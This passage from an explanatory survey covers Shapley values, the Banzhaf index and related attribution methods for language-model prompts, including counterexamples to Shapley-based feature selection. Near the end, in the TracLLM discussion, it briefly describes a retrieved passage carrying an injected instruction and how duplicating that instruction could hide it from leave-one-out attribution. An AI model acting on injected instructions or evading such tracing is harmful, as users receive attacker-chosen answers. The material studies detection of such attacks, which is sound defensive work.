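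Probabilities themselves don't add up this way. Suppose an answer has two tokens. Word a raises the probability of the first from ⅛ to ½, word b raises that of the second from ¼ to ½, and neither word affects the other token.

| Quantity explained | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of token 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Probability of token 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.219 |
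| Log-probability (base 2) of token 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-probability (base 2) of token 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-probability (base 2) of the whole answer | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every row satisfies efficiency for its own game. The first two rows add up to 0.375 and 0.25, far more than the scores for the whole answer, while the log-probability rows add up exactly. The additivity axiom still holds throughout, because it covers only sums and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the two token games.

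The two scales can give a score opposite signs, but only if v is non-monotone. Suppose word a raises the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.70 when it is added first, and lowers it from 0.10 to 0.02 when b is already present. On the probability scale, its Shapley value is ½ × (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.06. On the natural logarithm scale, it is ½ × (0.34 − 1.61) = −0.64, because a fall from 0.10 to 0.02 is a fivefold drop. If a had raised the probability in both contexts, both scores would be positive, since logarithms preserve the direction of every change.

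Scoring a fixed answer by its log-probability also avoids the problem of random draws. The probability depends only on the model and the prompt, so apart from small numerical variations it is the same on every call, which makes the value function fixed. But Mindful Modeler notes that GPT-5 and Claude provide no log-probabilities, and that some other commercial models give them only for the most likely tokens. That leaves methods like llmSHAP's, which need only the text of the answers.

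*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a method with a confusingly similar name, uses additivity differently. It looks for the words in a source document that support a particular word in the answer. For each answer token, it finds the places in the document whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that token, and lets the tokens at those places vote on what comes next. The value is 1 if the vote produces the answer's token and 0 otherwise. Adding a document token can swing the vote either way, so the game is non-monotone, and the method uses an exact algorithm that allows contributions of −1 as well as 1. It then adds the scores across the answer's tokens, as linearity permits. The sum explains how many tokens the vote gets right, not whether it gets the whole phrase right.

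### The experiment with symptom lists

Naudot and colleagues ran their four methods on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to a low 0.2. The symptom lists came from a public dataset and had 4 to 10 symptoms per patient. The paper does not recommend using language models for diagnosis. For each patient, the researchers treated the scores from fresh draws as the gold standard and compared them with the scores from the other three methods, which need less computation. They again used cosine similarity, this time between lists of scores.

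Cached draws agreed with the standard most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Leave-one-out scores fluctuated considerably, and a sliding window of three fell in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the two full methods, and roughly linearly for leave-one-out and the sliding window. The timings come from only two runs for each number of symptoms.

The gold standard is also a noisy run. Fresh and cached draws estimate the same expected scores with the same amount of noise per symptom, so how closely they agree depends mainly on how much the model's answers vary. Comparing two fresh runs would have shown how closely runs agree when they differ only by noise.

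Noise may also partly explain why leave-one-out did poorly. Each of its scores is the difference between two answers, so if individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.05, each score has one of 0.07. A Shapley score for ten symptoms averages over 1,024 answers, which reduces its standard deviation to 0.011. The researchers did repeat the comparison at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, but they put "deterministic" in quotation marks because commercial models can still vary under those settings.

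Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the scores. If a diagnosis needs all ten symptoms, leave-one-out gives each of them 1 and the Shapley value gives each 0.1. The two lists are proportional, so their cosine similarity is 1, even though one sums to 10 and the other to 1. The experiment therefore doesn't test efficiency, the axiom on which the fresh and cached methods differ in the paper's table.

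Naudot and colleagues also suggest that smaller windows don't make the approximation proportionally worse, but they tested only one window size between the two extremes, on one model and one kind of prompt. Symptom lists are a favourable case for a window, because neighbouring items need not be grammatically connected. In a sentence, a negation and the verb it reverses can easily be more than three words apart.

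## Choosing features by Shapley value: the counterexamples of Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen

Even when Shapley values satisfy all four axioms exactly, using them to select features by keeping the highest-scoring ones and dropping the rest needs a separate justification. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue in *Shapley values for feature selection* that the axioms don't guarantee a good selection and sometimes hinder it.

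### Ranking features and keeping the top k

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen examine a procedure in which an analyst picks a value function, computes the Shapley value of every feature and keeps the k features with the highest values. A variant keeps every feature whose value is above some threshold. They cite four articles that recommend some version of this procedure and two that apply it without modification.

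Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen consider how to choose the input features for a model before it is trained. A hospital, for example, might want to predict an illness from as few tests as possible. Here v(S) measures how well a model predicts across a whole dataset when it has only the features in S, and every extra feature has a drawback.

Choosing the words of one prompt is a different task because the model is already trained and there is only one text. Here v(S) is the output when the model gets only the words in S. Any result that follows from the values v(S) alone applies to both tasks, because the Shapley formula uses only these values. Arguments about how features correlate across a dataset apply less directly, since a single prompt has no such correlations to measure.

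### Two monotone games with misleading scores

Fryer and colleagues make their case with two small games, each with three features.

| Coalition | Taxicab game | Secret-holder game |
|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 |
| {1} | 3 | 0 |
| {2} | 7 | 7 |
| {3} | 10 | 7 |
| {1, 2} | 7 | 10 |
| {1, 3} | 10 | 10 |
| {2, 3} | 10 | 7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley values of 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 4 |

In the taxicab game, three passengers live along one road and share a taxi, and the fare depends on the farthest stop. A sensible way to divide the fare is to split the cost of each stretch equally among the passengers who use it. All three use the first stretch, which costs 3, so each pays 1. Passengers 2 and 3 split the next 4, and passenger 3 alone pays the last 3.

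The Shapley value is less useful for selecting features. Feature 3 alone is worth 10, and the other two add nothing once it is present. The ranking puts feature 3 first, so someone who keeps only one feature chooses correctly. But the scores don't show that one is enough, and keeping every feature with a positive score would keep all three. Fryer and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which gives features 1 and 2 credit for what they add in coalitions without feature 3, even though nobody would choose those coalitions.

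In the secret-holder game, feature 1 is worthless alone but raises the value of either other feature from 7 to 10. Its contributions are 0 to the empty set, 3 to {2}, 3 to {3} and 3 to {2, 3}, with weights of ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓, so its Shapley value is 2. Feature 2 contributes 7 to the empty set, 10 to {1} and nothing to the other two coalitions, so its Shapley value is 7/3 + 10/6 = 4, and feature 3 has the same value by symmetry. Selecting the top two features therefore keeps 2 and 3, which are worth 7 together, although either of them with feature 1 would be worth 10.

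Part of the trouble is that the empty set has a weight of ⅓, so feature 1 loses credit for being useless alone, even if the analyst intends to keep two features. Fryer and colleagues also connect the game with balanced contributions, a condition that can replace nullity, symmetry and additivity in the uniqueness theorem. It requires that, for any two features, adding either one to the game changes the other's score by the same amount. Here, adding feature 2 raises feature 1's score from 1.5 to 2, and adding feature 1 raises feature 2's score from 3.5 to 4. Both increases are 0.5, although every good pair includes feature 1.

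Symmetry alone is enough to cause a failure here. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule gives them the same score. If that score is higher than feature 1's, the top two features are worth only 7. If it is lower, feature 1 ranks first but is worth nothing. If all three scores tie, the choice is random. The order 2, 1, 3 would work for every k, but it puts feature 1 between two features that should get equal credit.

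Leave-one-out scores have the same limitation. In the taxicab game they are 0, 0 and 3, which correctly singles out feature 3. In the secret-holder game they are 3, 0 and 0, so an analyst who kept only features with positive scores would keep feature 1 alone, a feature set with a value of 0.

Fryer and colleagues also point out that computing exact Shapley values requires v for every coalition, and anyone who has all those values can just pick the best coalition. Ranking features by their Shapley values saves work only if the analyst estimates them from a sample of coalitions.

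### When the full set is not the best set

Adding a feature never lowers v in either game, so these problems can arise even when the output is monotone. Fryer and colleagues separately discuss non-monotone value functions, which are common in feature selection. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, for example, combine a reward for fitting the data with a penalty for each parameter, so an extra feature can lower the total.

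Efficiency still holds for such functions. But the amount it distributes is the value of the full set, and some smaller set may be worth more. Suppose v(∅) = 0, v({a}) = 0.9, v({b}) = 0.6 and v({a, b}) = 0.7. Then

φ(a) = ½ × [(0.9 − 0) + (0.7 − 0.6)] = 0.5

φ(b) = ½ × [(0.6 − 0) + (0.7 − 0.9)] = 0.2

The scores sum to 0.7, as efficiency requires. Both are positive, even though adding b to a lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.7. Someone who keeps every feature with a positive score would therefore keep b and get the lower output. The sign can also be a correct guide to which feature to drop. In the sector classifier's technology game, "lending" had a negative score, and removing it raises the output from 0.56 to 0.82.

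The taxicab game becomes non-monotone if we subtract a penalty of 1 for each feature included. By additivity, every Shapley value falls by 1, to 0, 2 and 5, and these sum to 7, the net value of the full set. The best choice is feature 3 alone, with a net value of 9, but keeping every feature with a positive Shapley value selects 2 and 3, for a net value of 8. Feature 2 would have a positive Shapley value at any penalty below 3, although adding it to feature 3 lowers the net value by the full penalty.

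Amara and colleagues cite this paper in support of SyntaxShap, but they conclude that non-monotonicity breaks efficiency. In Fryer and colleagues' argument, efficiency still holds, since the scores sum to the value of the full set. Their objection is that the full set may not be the one to keep.

Amara and colleagues also use the paper to defend SyntaxShap's loss of efficiency, but the defence is weak. The paper's counterexamples show that Shapley values can select features badly, which is not evidence that a rule without efficiency selects better. The counterexamples also concern feature selection, whereas Amara and colleagues present SyntaxShap as a way to explain predictions.

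### Simulations with known answers

Fryer and colleagues also generated data from formulas they chose, so they knew which features an ideal model would use. The first two designs come from Ma and Tourani's *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020). Both concern the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that, once known, makes the other features uninformative about the outcome.

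#### First Markov boundary experiment

The outcome Y is the sum of three independent features, X₁, X₂ and X₃, plus random noise. A fourth feature, Z, is the same sum plus separate noise. The three features and the two noise terms each have variance 4. Z adds nothing once a model has the three X features, so those three form the Markov boundary. The value function is R², the share of the variance in Y that a linear regression explains.

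| Features in the regression | R² |
|---|---|
| One X | 0.25 |
| Z | 0.56 |
| Two X | 0.50 |
| One X and Z | 0.58 |
| Two X and Z | 0.63 |
| Three X, with or without Z | 0.75 |

Z raises R² by 0.56 if it is added first, 0.33 if second, 0.13 if third and 0 if last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.255, while each X feature gets 0.165. Keeping the top three features therefore keeps Z and two of the X features, which gives an R² of 0.63 instead of the 0.75 that the three X features give.

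Whether the ranking is wrong depends on how many features the analyst wants. Z is the best single feature, and Z with one X is the best pair, but the best set of three leaves Z out. No fixed ranking can produce all three sets, so the ranking treated as correct in this experiment suits an analyst who wants three features.

Fryer and colleagues repeated the test on a million simulated cases with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, the average size of a feature's score across individual predictions. Z again ranked first, with a value of 1.4 compared with 1.1 for each X.

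A third method, SAGE, ranked the features correctly, giving each X a value of 4 and Z a value of 1. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines SAGE as a Shapley value of a model's loss, its average prediction error. Here v(S) is how much the loss falls when the model uses the features in S instead of always predicting the average.

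Explaining the loss does not by itself keep Z from ranking first. Covert and colleagues define SAGE by filling in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. For squared error and an ideal model, v(S) is then R² times 16, the variance of Y. The SAGE values would be 16 times the earlier Shapley values, or about 4.1 for Z and 2.6 for each X.

In practice, the SAGE algorithm takes the same shortcut as KernelSHAP and draws missing features from their overall distribution, as Covert and colleagues explain and *iSAGE* (2023) notes. An ideal model predicts X₁ + X₂ + X₃ without using Z. Under this shortcut, each X reduces that model's squared error by 4 in every coalition, and Z does not reduce it. The reported scores are close to these values, and Z's score of 1 suggests that the trained model made some use of Z.

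The shortcut tests the model on unrealistic combinations, such as three high X values with a low Z. Covert and colleagues regard it as an undesirable approximation and encourage work to replace it. In this experiment, however, it ranks the features correctly, unlike the definition it approximates.

#### Second Markov boundary experiment

In the second design, feature C has four equally likely values. Two binary features, A and B, together encode C, each with a 5% chance of error. The outcome is usually 1 if A and B are equal and usually 0 if they differ. C affects the outcome only through A and B, which therefore form the Markov boundary.

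The value function is the accuracy of the best possible classifier. Accuracy is 0.50 with no features, about 0.53 with A or B alone, 0.82 with C alone, 0.86 with C and one of the others, and 0.90 with A and B, with or without C. C's Shapley value is 0.22, which is more than A's and B's combined, at 0.09 each. Keeping the two features with the highest Shapley values, C and either A or B, therefore gives accuracy four points lower than keeping A and B. As before, C is the best choice for someone who can keep only one feature.

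| Method | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of accuracy | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1.43 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SAGE | 0.0003 | 0.0797 | 0.0787 |

Fryer and colleagues then simulated 20 more datasets with error rates from 5% to 95%. SAGE ranked the features well throughout, but the other two methods did poorly when the rate was below about 20% or above about 80%. C is most informative about A and B at those rates, since a feature that is wrong 95% of the time is as useful as one that is right 95% of the time.

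Ma and Tourani show that redundancy doesn't always make the ranking wrong. If one feature contains all the information another has about the outcome, but not the reverse, the first always gets the higher Shapley value. The ranking goes wrong in their examples because Z and C are redundant only when several features are present together.

They also show that, for an ideal predictor and under standard assumptions about the data, a feature with a direct link to the outcome adds something to every coalition. A single marginal contribution of zero therefore rules out a direct link. The Shapley value loses this information because it averages the marginal contributions.

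#### The secret holder and the taxicab with simulated data

In the third simulation, the outcome depends directly on X₂ and X₃ with strength t₁, and on the products X₁X₂ and X₁X₃ with strength t₂. Like the secret holder, X₁ has no effect alone. Fryer and colleagues varied both strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.05, which gave 81 × 81 = 6,561 datasets of 1,000 observations each. The value function was the gain in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data.

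Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen looked for datasets in which X₂ and X₃ both outranked X₁, even though X₁ paired with either one was better than X₂ paired with X₃. These datasets lay in narrow bands where t₂ exceeded t₁ in magnitude by up to about 0.4. The bands cover a little under a fifth of the grid's area.

For t₁ = 2 and t₂ = 2.2, the Shapley values were 0.50 for X₁, 0.52 for X₂ and 0.51 for X₃. The top two features, X₂ and X₃, had a value of 0.27 together, while either pair with X₁ had 0.34. All three features together had a value of 1.52, so whether to drop a feature matters much more than which one to drop.

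SAGE failed here too, giving X₁ a score of 4.6 and the others 5.8 and 5.9. The three features are independent, so the shortcut gives the same result as the definition and can't correct the ranking. The interactions explain the scores. With an ideal model and squared error, X₂ and X₃ each reduce the error by 4 on their own and by a further 4.84 jointly with X₁. Splitting the joint reductions equally gives X₁ 4.84 and the other two 6.42 each.

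The last simulation recreates the taxicab example. Three features vary around means of 5, 10 and 20, and the outcome is the largest of them plus noise. The model predicts the largest feature available to it, and v is the reduction in squared error compared with always predicting zero. Fryer and colleagues report a v of 210 for feature 1 alone, 371 for feature 2 with or without feature 1, and 546 for any set with feature 3. The Shapley values are 70, 151 and 325. The stated means would give smaller values of v, about 174, 299 and 401, but in the same pattern.

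Fryer and colleagues conclude that the choice of game matters most. Mean absolute SHAP did badly in all three simulations where they tried it, while SAGE did well in two, although both methods use the Shapley formula. They warn that presenting the axioms as "favourable and fair" encourages "magical thinking" about what the scores can do.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen built these cases to make selection fail, so the results don't show how often it fails on ordinary data. Covert and colleagues offer some evidence on that. They drew several thousand random sets of features for each of five datasets, retrained a model on each set, and measured how well the sum of the features' scores tracked the model's performance.

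| Dataset | SAGE | Each feature alone | Leave-one-out with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Bike rentals | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Credit quality | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Breast cancer genes | 0.86 | 0.87 | −0.04 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.45 |

The figures are correlations, and SAGE's are the best or close to the best on every dataset. Leave-one-out does badly on the digits because neighbouring pixels are redundant, so removing one makes almost no difference. However, scoring each feature alone, which ignores interactions, does nearly as well as SAGE. These datasets therefore provide little evidence that selection needs the Shapley average.

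### Axioms for a rule that picks a set

A selection rule returns a set of features, so the Shapley axioms don't apply to it directly. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues look for counterpart axioms that hold for methods searching for the best coalition.

| Shapley axiom | Counterpart for the best coalition |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | None |
| Symmetry | If i and j are interchangeable and a best coalition has i but not j, swapping them gives another best coalition |
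| Nullity | If a feature never changes v, some best coalition leaves it out |
| Additivity | None |

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen add a counterpart of marginalism, the principle that only marginal contributions matter. Their version requires that if each feature's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the same coalitions are best in both.

The selection version of symmetry avoids the difficulty in the secret-holder game. Features 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so since {1, 2} is a best coalition, {1, 3} must be one too. A rule may return either coalition, and it doesn't have to keep both interchangeable features or drop both.

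Efficiency has no counterpart because a selected set of features contains no scores to add up. Additivity has no counterpart either, because the best choice in each of two games doesn't determine the best choice in their sum. Suppose an analyst can keep only one of three features, worth 3, 0 and 2 in one game and 0, 3 and 2 in another. The first feature is best in one game and the second is best in the other. When the games are added, the features are worth 3, 3 and 4, so the third is best.

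Covert and colleagues note that the remaining properties don't determine a unique selection rule. Someone who wants to justify a choice of features by axioms therefore has no equivalent of Shapley's theorem to rely on.

### Statistical criticisms of the axioms

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to the additivity axiom in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). They quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the others. The other three axioms alone allow a rule that gives null features zero and every other feature an equal share, which would be 3⅓ each in the taxicab game. Additivity excludes this rule, but Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some non-additive models.

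Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs, with independent features that average zero. Whenever an input is missing, the expected output is zero, so v is zero for every coalition except the full set and all the features get equal scores. If the inputs are 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each gets 5. But raising the first input by 1 would add 10 to the output, while raising the second by 1 would add 1. Equal scores are reasonable if the aim is to credit inputs that are both necessary, but they don't help someone who wants to know which input to change.

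Another example from Kumar and colleagues, about redundant features, matters more for selection. Suppose features A and B are worth 3 each alone and 9 together, so each gets 4.5. If we add an exact copy of B, A's score rises to 5, while B and its copy get 2 each, for a total of 4, which is less than B had before. A and B are no longer tied, even though the model and its predictions can stay the same. In a text, splitting a repeated phrase into two features could change the ranking in the same way.

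Kumar and colleagues list questions that data scientists want to answer, including whether a model would be more accurate with or without a certain feature. They doubt that Shapley values answer this directly. A feature's marginal contribution answers it for one set of other features, but the Shapley value averages the marginal contributions over all such sets, including ones the data scientist isn't considering.

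Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, make a similar objection from statistics. They argue that most subsets of the features give poor models, so it is unclear why a measure of importance should depend on them. They also question efficiency, which they describe as a requirement of additivity, because there is no obvious reason for importance to add up when features interact. They add that it is unclear what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, or whether a feature with ten times another's score is ten times as important.

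They prefer LOCO, a leave-one-out score for a whole dataset, which has a plain meaning. It measures how much the prediction error rises without the feature. But both measures can mislead when features are correlated. Suppose ten features are exact copies of one another, each with a variance of 1, and the outcome is the sum of the first nine. LOCO gives all ten features zero, because removing any one of them doesn't raise the error. The Shapley value divides the explained variance of 81 equally, so the tenth feature gets 8.1 even though it isn't in the formula.

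The general formula that Verdinelli and Wasserman print for this case would give the tenth feature a value of 100. This must be a slip, because efficiency requires the values of all ten features to sum to only 81. Their underlying point still holds, although no one could tell from any dataset which of ten identical features the formula uses.

Verdinelli and Wasserman propose different axioms. A feature's importance should be zero exactly when the best prediction doesn't depend on it, it should not change with the correlation between features, and in a linear model it should equal the square of the feature's coefficient. The Shapley value generally violates the first two. However, the measures that satisfy all three are harder to estimate, and they recommend a modified version of LOCO that only partly corrects for correlation.

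Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, build on this work but reject the requirement that correlation between features never affect their importance. For example, a house's floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information, and whether to lower their importance because of that overlap depends on the purpose. They propose replacing the full list with one minimal axiom, that a feature has zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

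Nullity requires a score of zero only if a feature adds nothing to any coalition. Suppose the outcome depends on one feature alone, and a second feature has a correlation of 0.6 with it. The second feature explains 36% of the variance in the outcome when the first is missing and adds nothing when the first is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two contributions, so it gets 18% of the total credit even though a model with the first feature doesn't need it.

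Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that SAGE as defined violates the minimal axiom and that the version with the shortcut satisfies it, under standard assumptions about the data. This result is consistent with the two Markov boundary experiments, where the shortcut version gave little credit to Z and almost none to C. In their own simulation with ten correlated features, only the measures that violate the axiom gave an irrelevant feature a clearly non-zero score.

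The minimal axiom also handles exact duplicates badly. Each copy adds nothing once the other is present, so both should get zero, and an analyst who drops every feature with a zero score loses the information they share. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and suggest removing duplicates first if necessary. Duplicates are harder to remove from a prompt, because two differently worded sentences can make the same point.

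### Whether attribution was meant for selection

The natural reply to the counterexamples is that Shapley values are meant to divide credit, not to select features. Scores of 1, 3 and 6 divide the taxi fare fairly, even though one passenger determines the total. Covert and colleagues present SAGE as a way to allocate credit. Sarpong and Commey, who cite the counterexamples, add that anyone using such scores for selection must match the game to the aim of the selection.

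This reply is right about the theorem, which does not cover choosing a subset, but it is less convincing as a defence of how researchers use and test the scores. Fryer and colleagues count the SAGE paper among those that suggest selecting features by Shapley value, and one of its experiments retrains a digit classifier on the highest-ranked pixels. Amara and colleagues likewise judge explanations by keeping the highest-scoring words. In the secret-holder game, the Shapley value gives scores of 2, 4 and 4, the only division of credit that satisfies all four axioms, but a test that keeps the top two features would penalise those scores.

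## Dropping efficiency: WeightedSHAP and the Banzhaf index

In the secret-holder game, the Shapley value puts a third of its weight on the empty set, where feature 1 contributes nothing. Moving that weight to larger coalitions would remedy this but violate efficiency, so some researchers give up efficiency and keep the other three axioms.

### Semivalues

Write Δₖ(i) for feature i's average marginal contribution to coalitions of k other features. A semivalue is a weighted average of these,

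φᵢ = w₀Δ₀(i) + w₁Δ₁(i) + … + wₙ₋₁Δₙ₋₁(i)

where the weights are never negative and sum to 1. The table gives four examples, with their weights for three features.

| Rule | What gets the weight | w₀, w₁, w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature alone | The empty set only | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shapley value | Every coalition size equally | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| Banzhaf index | Every coalition equally | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Leave-one-out | The set of all other features only | 0, 0, 1 |

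Every semivalue satisfies symmetry, nullity and additivity, for the same reasons as the Shapley value. But those three axioms also allow rules that are not semivalues, such as doubling every Shapley value. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists further conditions that exclude such rules. A feature that adds the same amount c to every coalition must score c, which makes the weights sum to 1. A feature that never lowers v must not get a negative score, which excludes negative weights.

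Adding efficiency leaves only the Shapley value. To see why, let aₖ be the average value of all coalitions with k features. Summing Δₖ(i) over all n features gives n(aₖ₊₁ − aₖ), so the scores of any semivalue sum to

n × [w₀(a₁ − a₀) + w₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + wₙ₋₁(aₙ − aₙ₋₁)]

Efficiency requires this to equal aₙ − a₀ in every game. The term a₁ appears once with weight nw₀ and once with weight −nw₁, so it cancels only if w₀ = w₁. The same holds for every intermediate size, so all the weights must be equal. Since they sum to 1, each is 1/n. The argument does not depend on whether v ever falls.

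With two features, the Banzhaf index equals the Shapley value, so it gives the same scores for "AI" and "lending" in the Upstart example. The two diverge in longer texts because most coalitions are of middling size. For a twenty-word prompt, the Banzhaf index puts 83% of its weight on coalitions with 7 to 12 of the other words, compared with 30% for the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index therefore mostly measures a word's effect when about half the prompt has been deleted.

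### Reweighting the secret-holder game

The average contributions in the secret-holder game are as follows.

| Feature | Δ₀ | Δ₁ | Δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3, each | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Feature 1 scores 3w₁ + 3w₂, and each of the others scores 7w₀ + 5w₁. Feature 1 therefore ranks first only if 3w₂ > 7w₀ + 2w₁. Because the weights sum to 1, this means w₂ must exceed w₀ by more than 0.4.

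The Banzhaf index fails this test. Its scores are 2.25, 4.25 and 4.25, which give the same ranking as the Shapley value, so an analyst who keeps the top two features still gets 7 instead of 10. The scores sum to 10.75, but the full set is worth 10. Dropping efficiency alone doesn't help, and no rule that gives equal weight to the smallest and largest coalitions can rank feature 1 first.

Someone choosing a pair might put all the weight on coalitions of size 1, since the second member of a pair joins one other feature. That also fails, giving scores of 3, 5 and 5. Feature 2 gets credit for a gain of 10 from joining feature 1, while feature 1 gets credit for only 3 from joining feature 2, although both steps lead to the same pair.

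Shifting weight towards larger coalitions can rank feature 1 first. The weighted Banzhaf index, which includes each of the other features with probability p, does so when p is above 0.7. Leave-one-out scores, which put all the weight on the largest coalition, also rank it first. In both cases, the top two features are feature 1 and either of the others, and together they have a value of 10.

### How WeightedSHAP chooses the weights

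Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, argue that no single set of weights suits every purpose, so they search for weights that do well on a measure the user picks. They estimate Δₖ(i) for every feature and coalition size, then rank the features by the absolute size of their scores under each of 13 sets of weights. For each prediction, they keep the set whose ranking does best on the user's measure. The candidates include the Shapley value, leave-one-out and each feature alone. Most of the others shift weight gradually towards small or large coalitions.

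WeightedSHAP's default measure is the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP), where lower is better. For each k, it takes the distance between the full prediction and the expected prediction from the top k features, then adds up these distances.

This measure doesn't correct the ranking in the secret-holder game. The ranking 2, 3, 1 leaves gaps of 3, 3 and 0, for an AUP of 6, while the ranking 1, 2, 3 leaves gaps of 10, 0 and 0, for an AUP of 10. Because WeightedSHAP minimises AUP, it would choose weights that put features 2 and 3 on top, as the Shapley value does. An analyst who wants two features would do better to tune on the value of the top two, which would make the search favour large coalitions.

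#### The 2022 experiments

Kwon and Zou tested the method on tabular data and images of digits, not on language models. In one simulation, a linear model had 100 features with a correlation of 0.6 between each pair, and only 20 directly affected the outcome. The figures are averages over 100 test cases.

| Method | AUP | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.49 | 9.23 |
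| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

Leave-one-out ranked the features better than the Shapley value but was the hardest to estimate, because it depends on a single coalition and errors can't average out across several. WeightedSHAP's lower AUP is limited evidence that it improves on the Shapley value, because its search minimised AUP over candidates that included the Shapley value and so could not have done worse on that measure.

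Predicting the real outcomes is a fairer test. Kwon and Zou used gradient-boosted trees on four regression datasets and eight classification datasets. On the real datasets, they tripled the number of features by adding correlated ones with no direct effect on the outcome. On data about aircraft wing noise, the top ten features from WeightedSHAP gave a mean squared error of 0.53, which the Shapley ranking never reached. On credit card fraud, WeightedSHAP's top 14 features gave an AUC of 0.995, where 1 means the model ranks every fraud above every normal payment. The Shapley ranking stayed below that figure. On some of the other datasets, the two methods performed similarly.

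WeightedSHAP can violate additivity because it chooses new weights for each game, although any fixed set of weights satisfies the axiom. If it chooses leave-one-out for v and the Shapley value for w, there may be no set of weights for v + w that reproduces the sum of the two sets of scores. WeightedSHAP still satisfies symmetry and nullity because every candidate set of weights does. An analyst who needs additivity can tune the weights on a separate set of prompts and then fix them.

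### The case against leave-one-out

When either of two duplicate words is enough for the answer, leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. An analyst who deletes every zero-scoring word then deletes both and loses the answer. The Banzhaf index avoids this by giving each word ½, as the Shapley value does.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One retrieved passage gives the date, and another contains an injected instruction to output the same date. Leave-one-out misses each passage's effect because the model can still get the date from the other. An attacker could exploit this by inserting the same malicious instruction twice.

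Scoring each passage alone avoids this problem but misses evidence that works only in combination. In another of their examples, one passage compares Alice with Bob and another compares Bob with Charlie. From the two together, the model concludes that Alice is taller than Charlie, which neither passage supports alone.

For selection, the problem with duplicates largely disappears if the analyst deletes one word at a time and recomputes the scores after each deletion. Once one duplicate is gone, the other scores 1. In the secret-holder game, this procedure first drops feature 2 or 3, since both score zero. It then drops feature 1, which has the lower score of the two left. The sets of three, two and one features that it keeps are worth 10, 10 and 7, the highest possible values for those sizes. No fixed symmetric score can do this, because the procedure treats two interchangeable features differently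 once it has deleted one.

For twenty words, the full sequence takes 210 model calls instead of 21, and it can still miss the best subset. In Fryer and colleagues' first Markov boundary experiment, it drops Z first. That leaves the best set of three, but the best pair includes Z.

### Semivalues on language models

Researchers have applied several of these rules to language models, but few have directly compared Banzhaf and Shapley scores. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses the Banzhaf index to study anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number in a question to pull the answer towards it. It divides each prompt into four fields, one of which holds the number, and uses log-probabilities as the values. Four fields have only 16 coalitions, so the scores are exact. Exact Shapley values would have needed the same 16 coalitions, so the Banzhaf index had no computational advantage here.

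ContextCite, a method for finding which parts of a context led to a statement, is also close to the Banzhaf index. It removes random parts of the context and fits a linear function to the resulting probabilities. If the fit used ordinary least squares and weighted every possible coalition equally, its coefficients would be exactly the Banzhaf scores. ContextCite adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

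Wang and colleagues compared such methods on long contexts, using six language models. Shapley values did best among the existing methods, ahead of ContextCite and leave-one-out, but required a lot of computation as the context grew. This is some evidence for the Shapley weights, although ContextCite's penalty and the limited number of samples could also explain ContextCite's weaker results.

Their own method, TracLLM, departs further from the axioms. It averages only the largest 20% or so of a passage's marginal contributions, because they argue that most of the contributions carry little information. On one question-answering dataset, TracLLM found 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had inserted. Selecting the largest contributions makes the rule non-additive and can hide a feature's harm to the output. In the earlier two-feature game, feature a raises the output by 0.3 on its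 own and lowers it by 0.3 when added to the other feature. Keeping only the larger contribution gives a score of 0.3, though deleting a from the full text would raise the output. The rule is reasonable for tracing what could have caused an answer, but not for deciding what to delete.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a test of methods that score single words, using a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Over 100 examples, KernelSHAP and two other methods that use many coalitions identified influential words better than leave-one-out did, whether the experimenters deleted words or replaced them with a mask token. On descriptions of medical emergencies, keeping only the highest-scoring words gave a higher probability than the full text, by 0.124 for the best method. The value function was therefore non-monotone, but the methods still picked out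 useful words.

### What the 2026 guide to power indices covers

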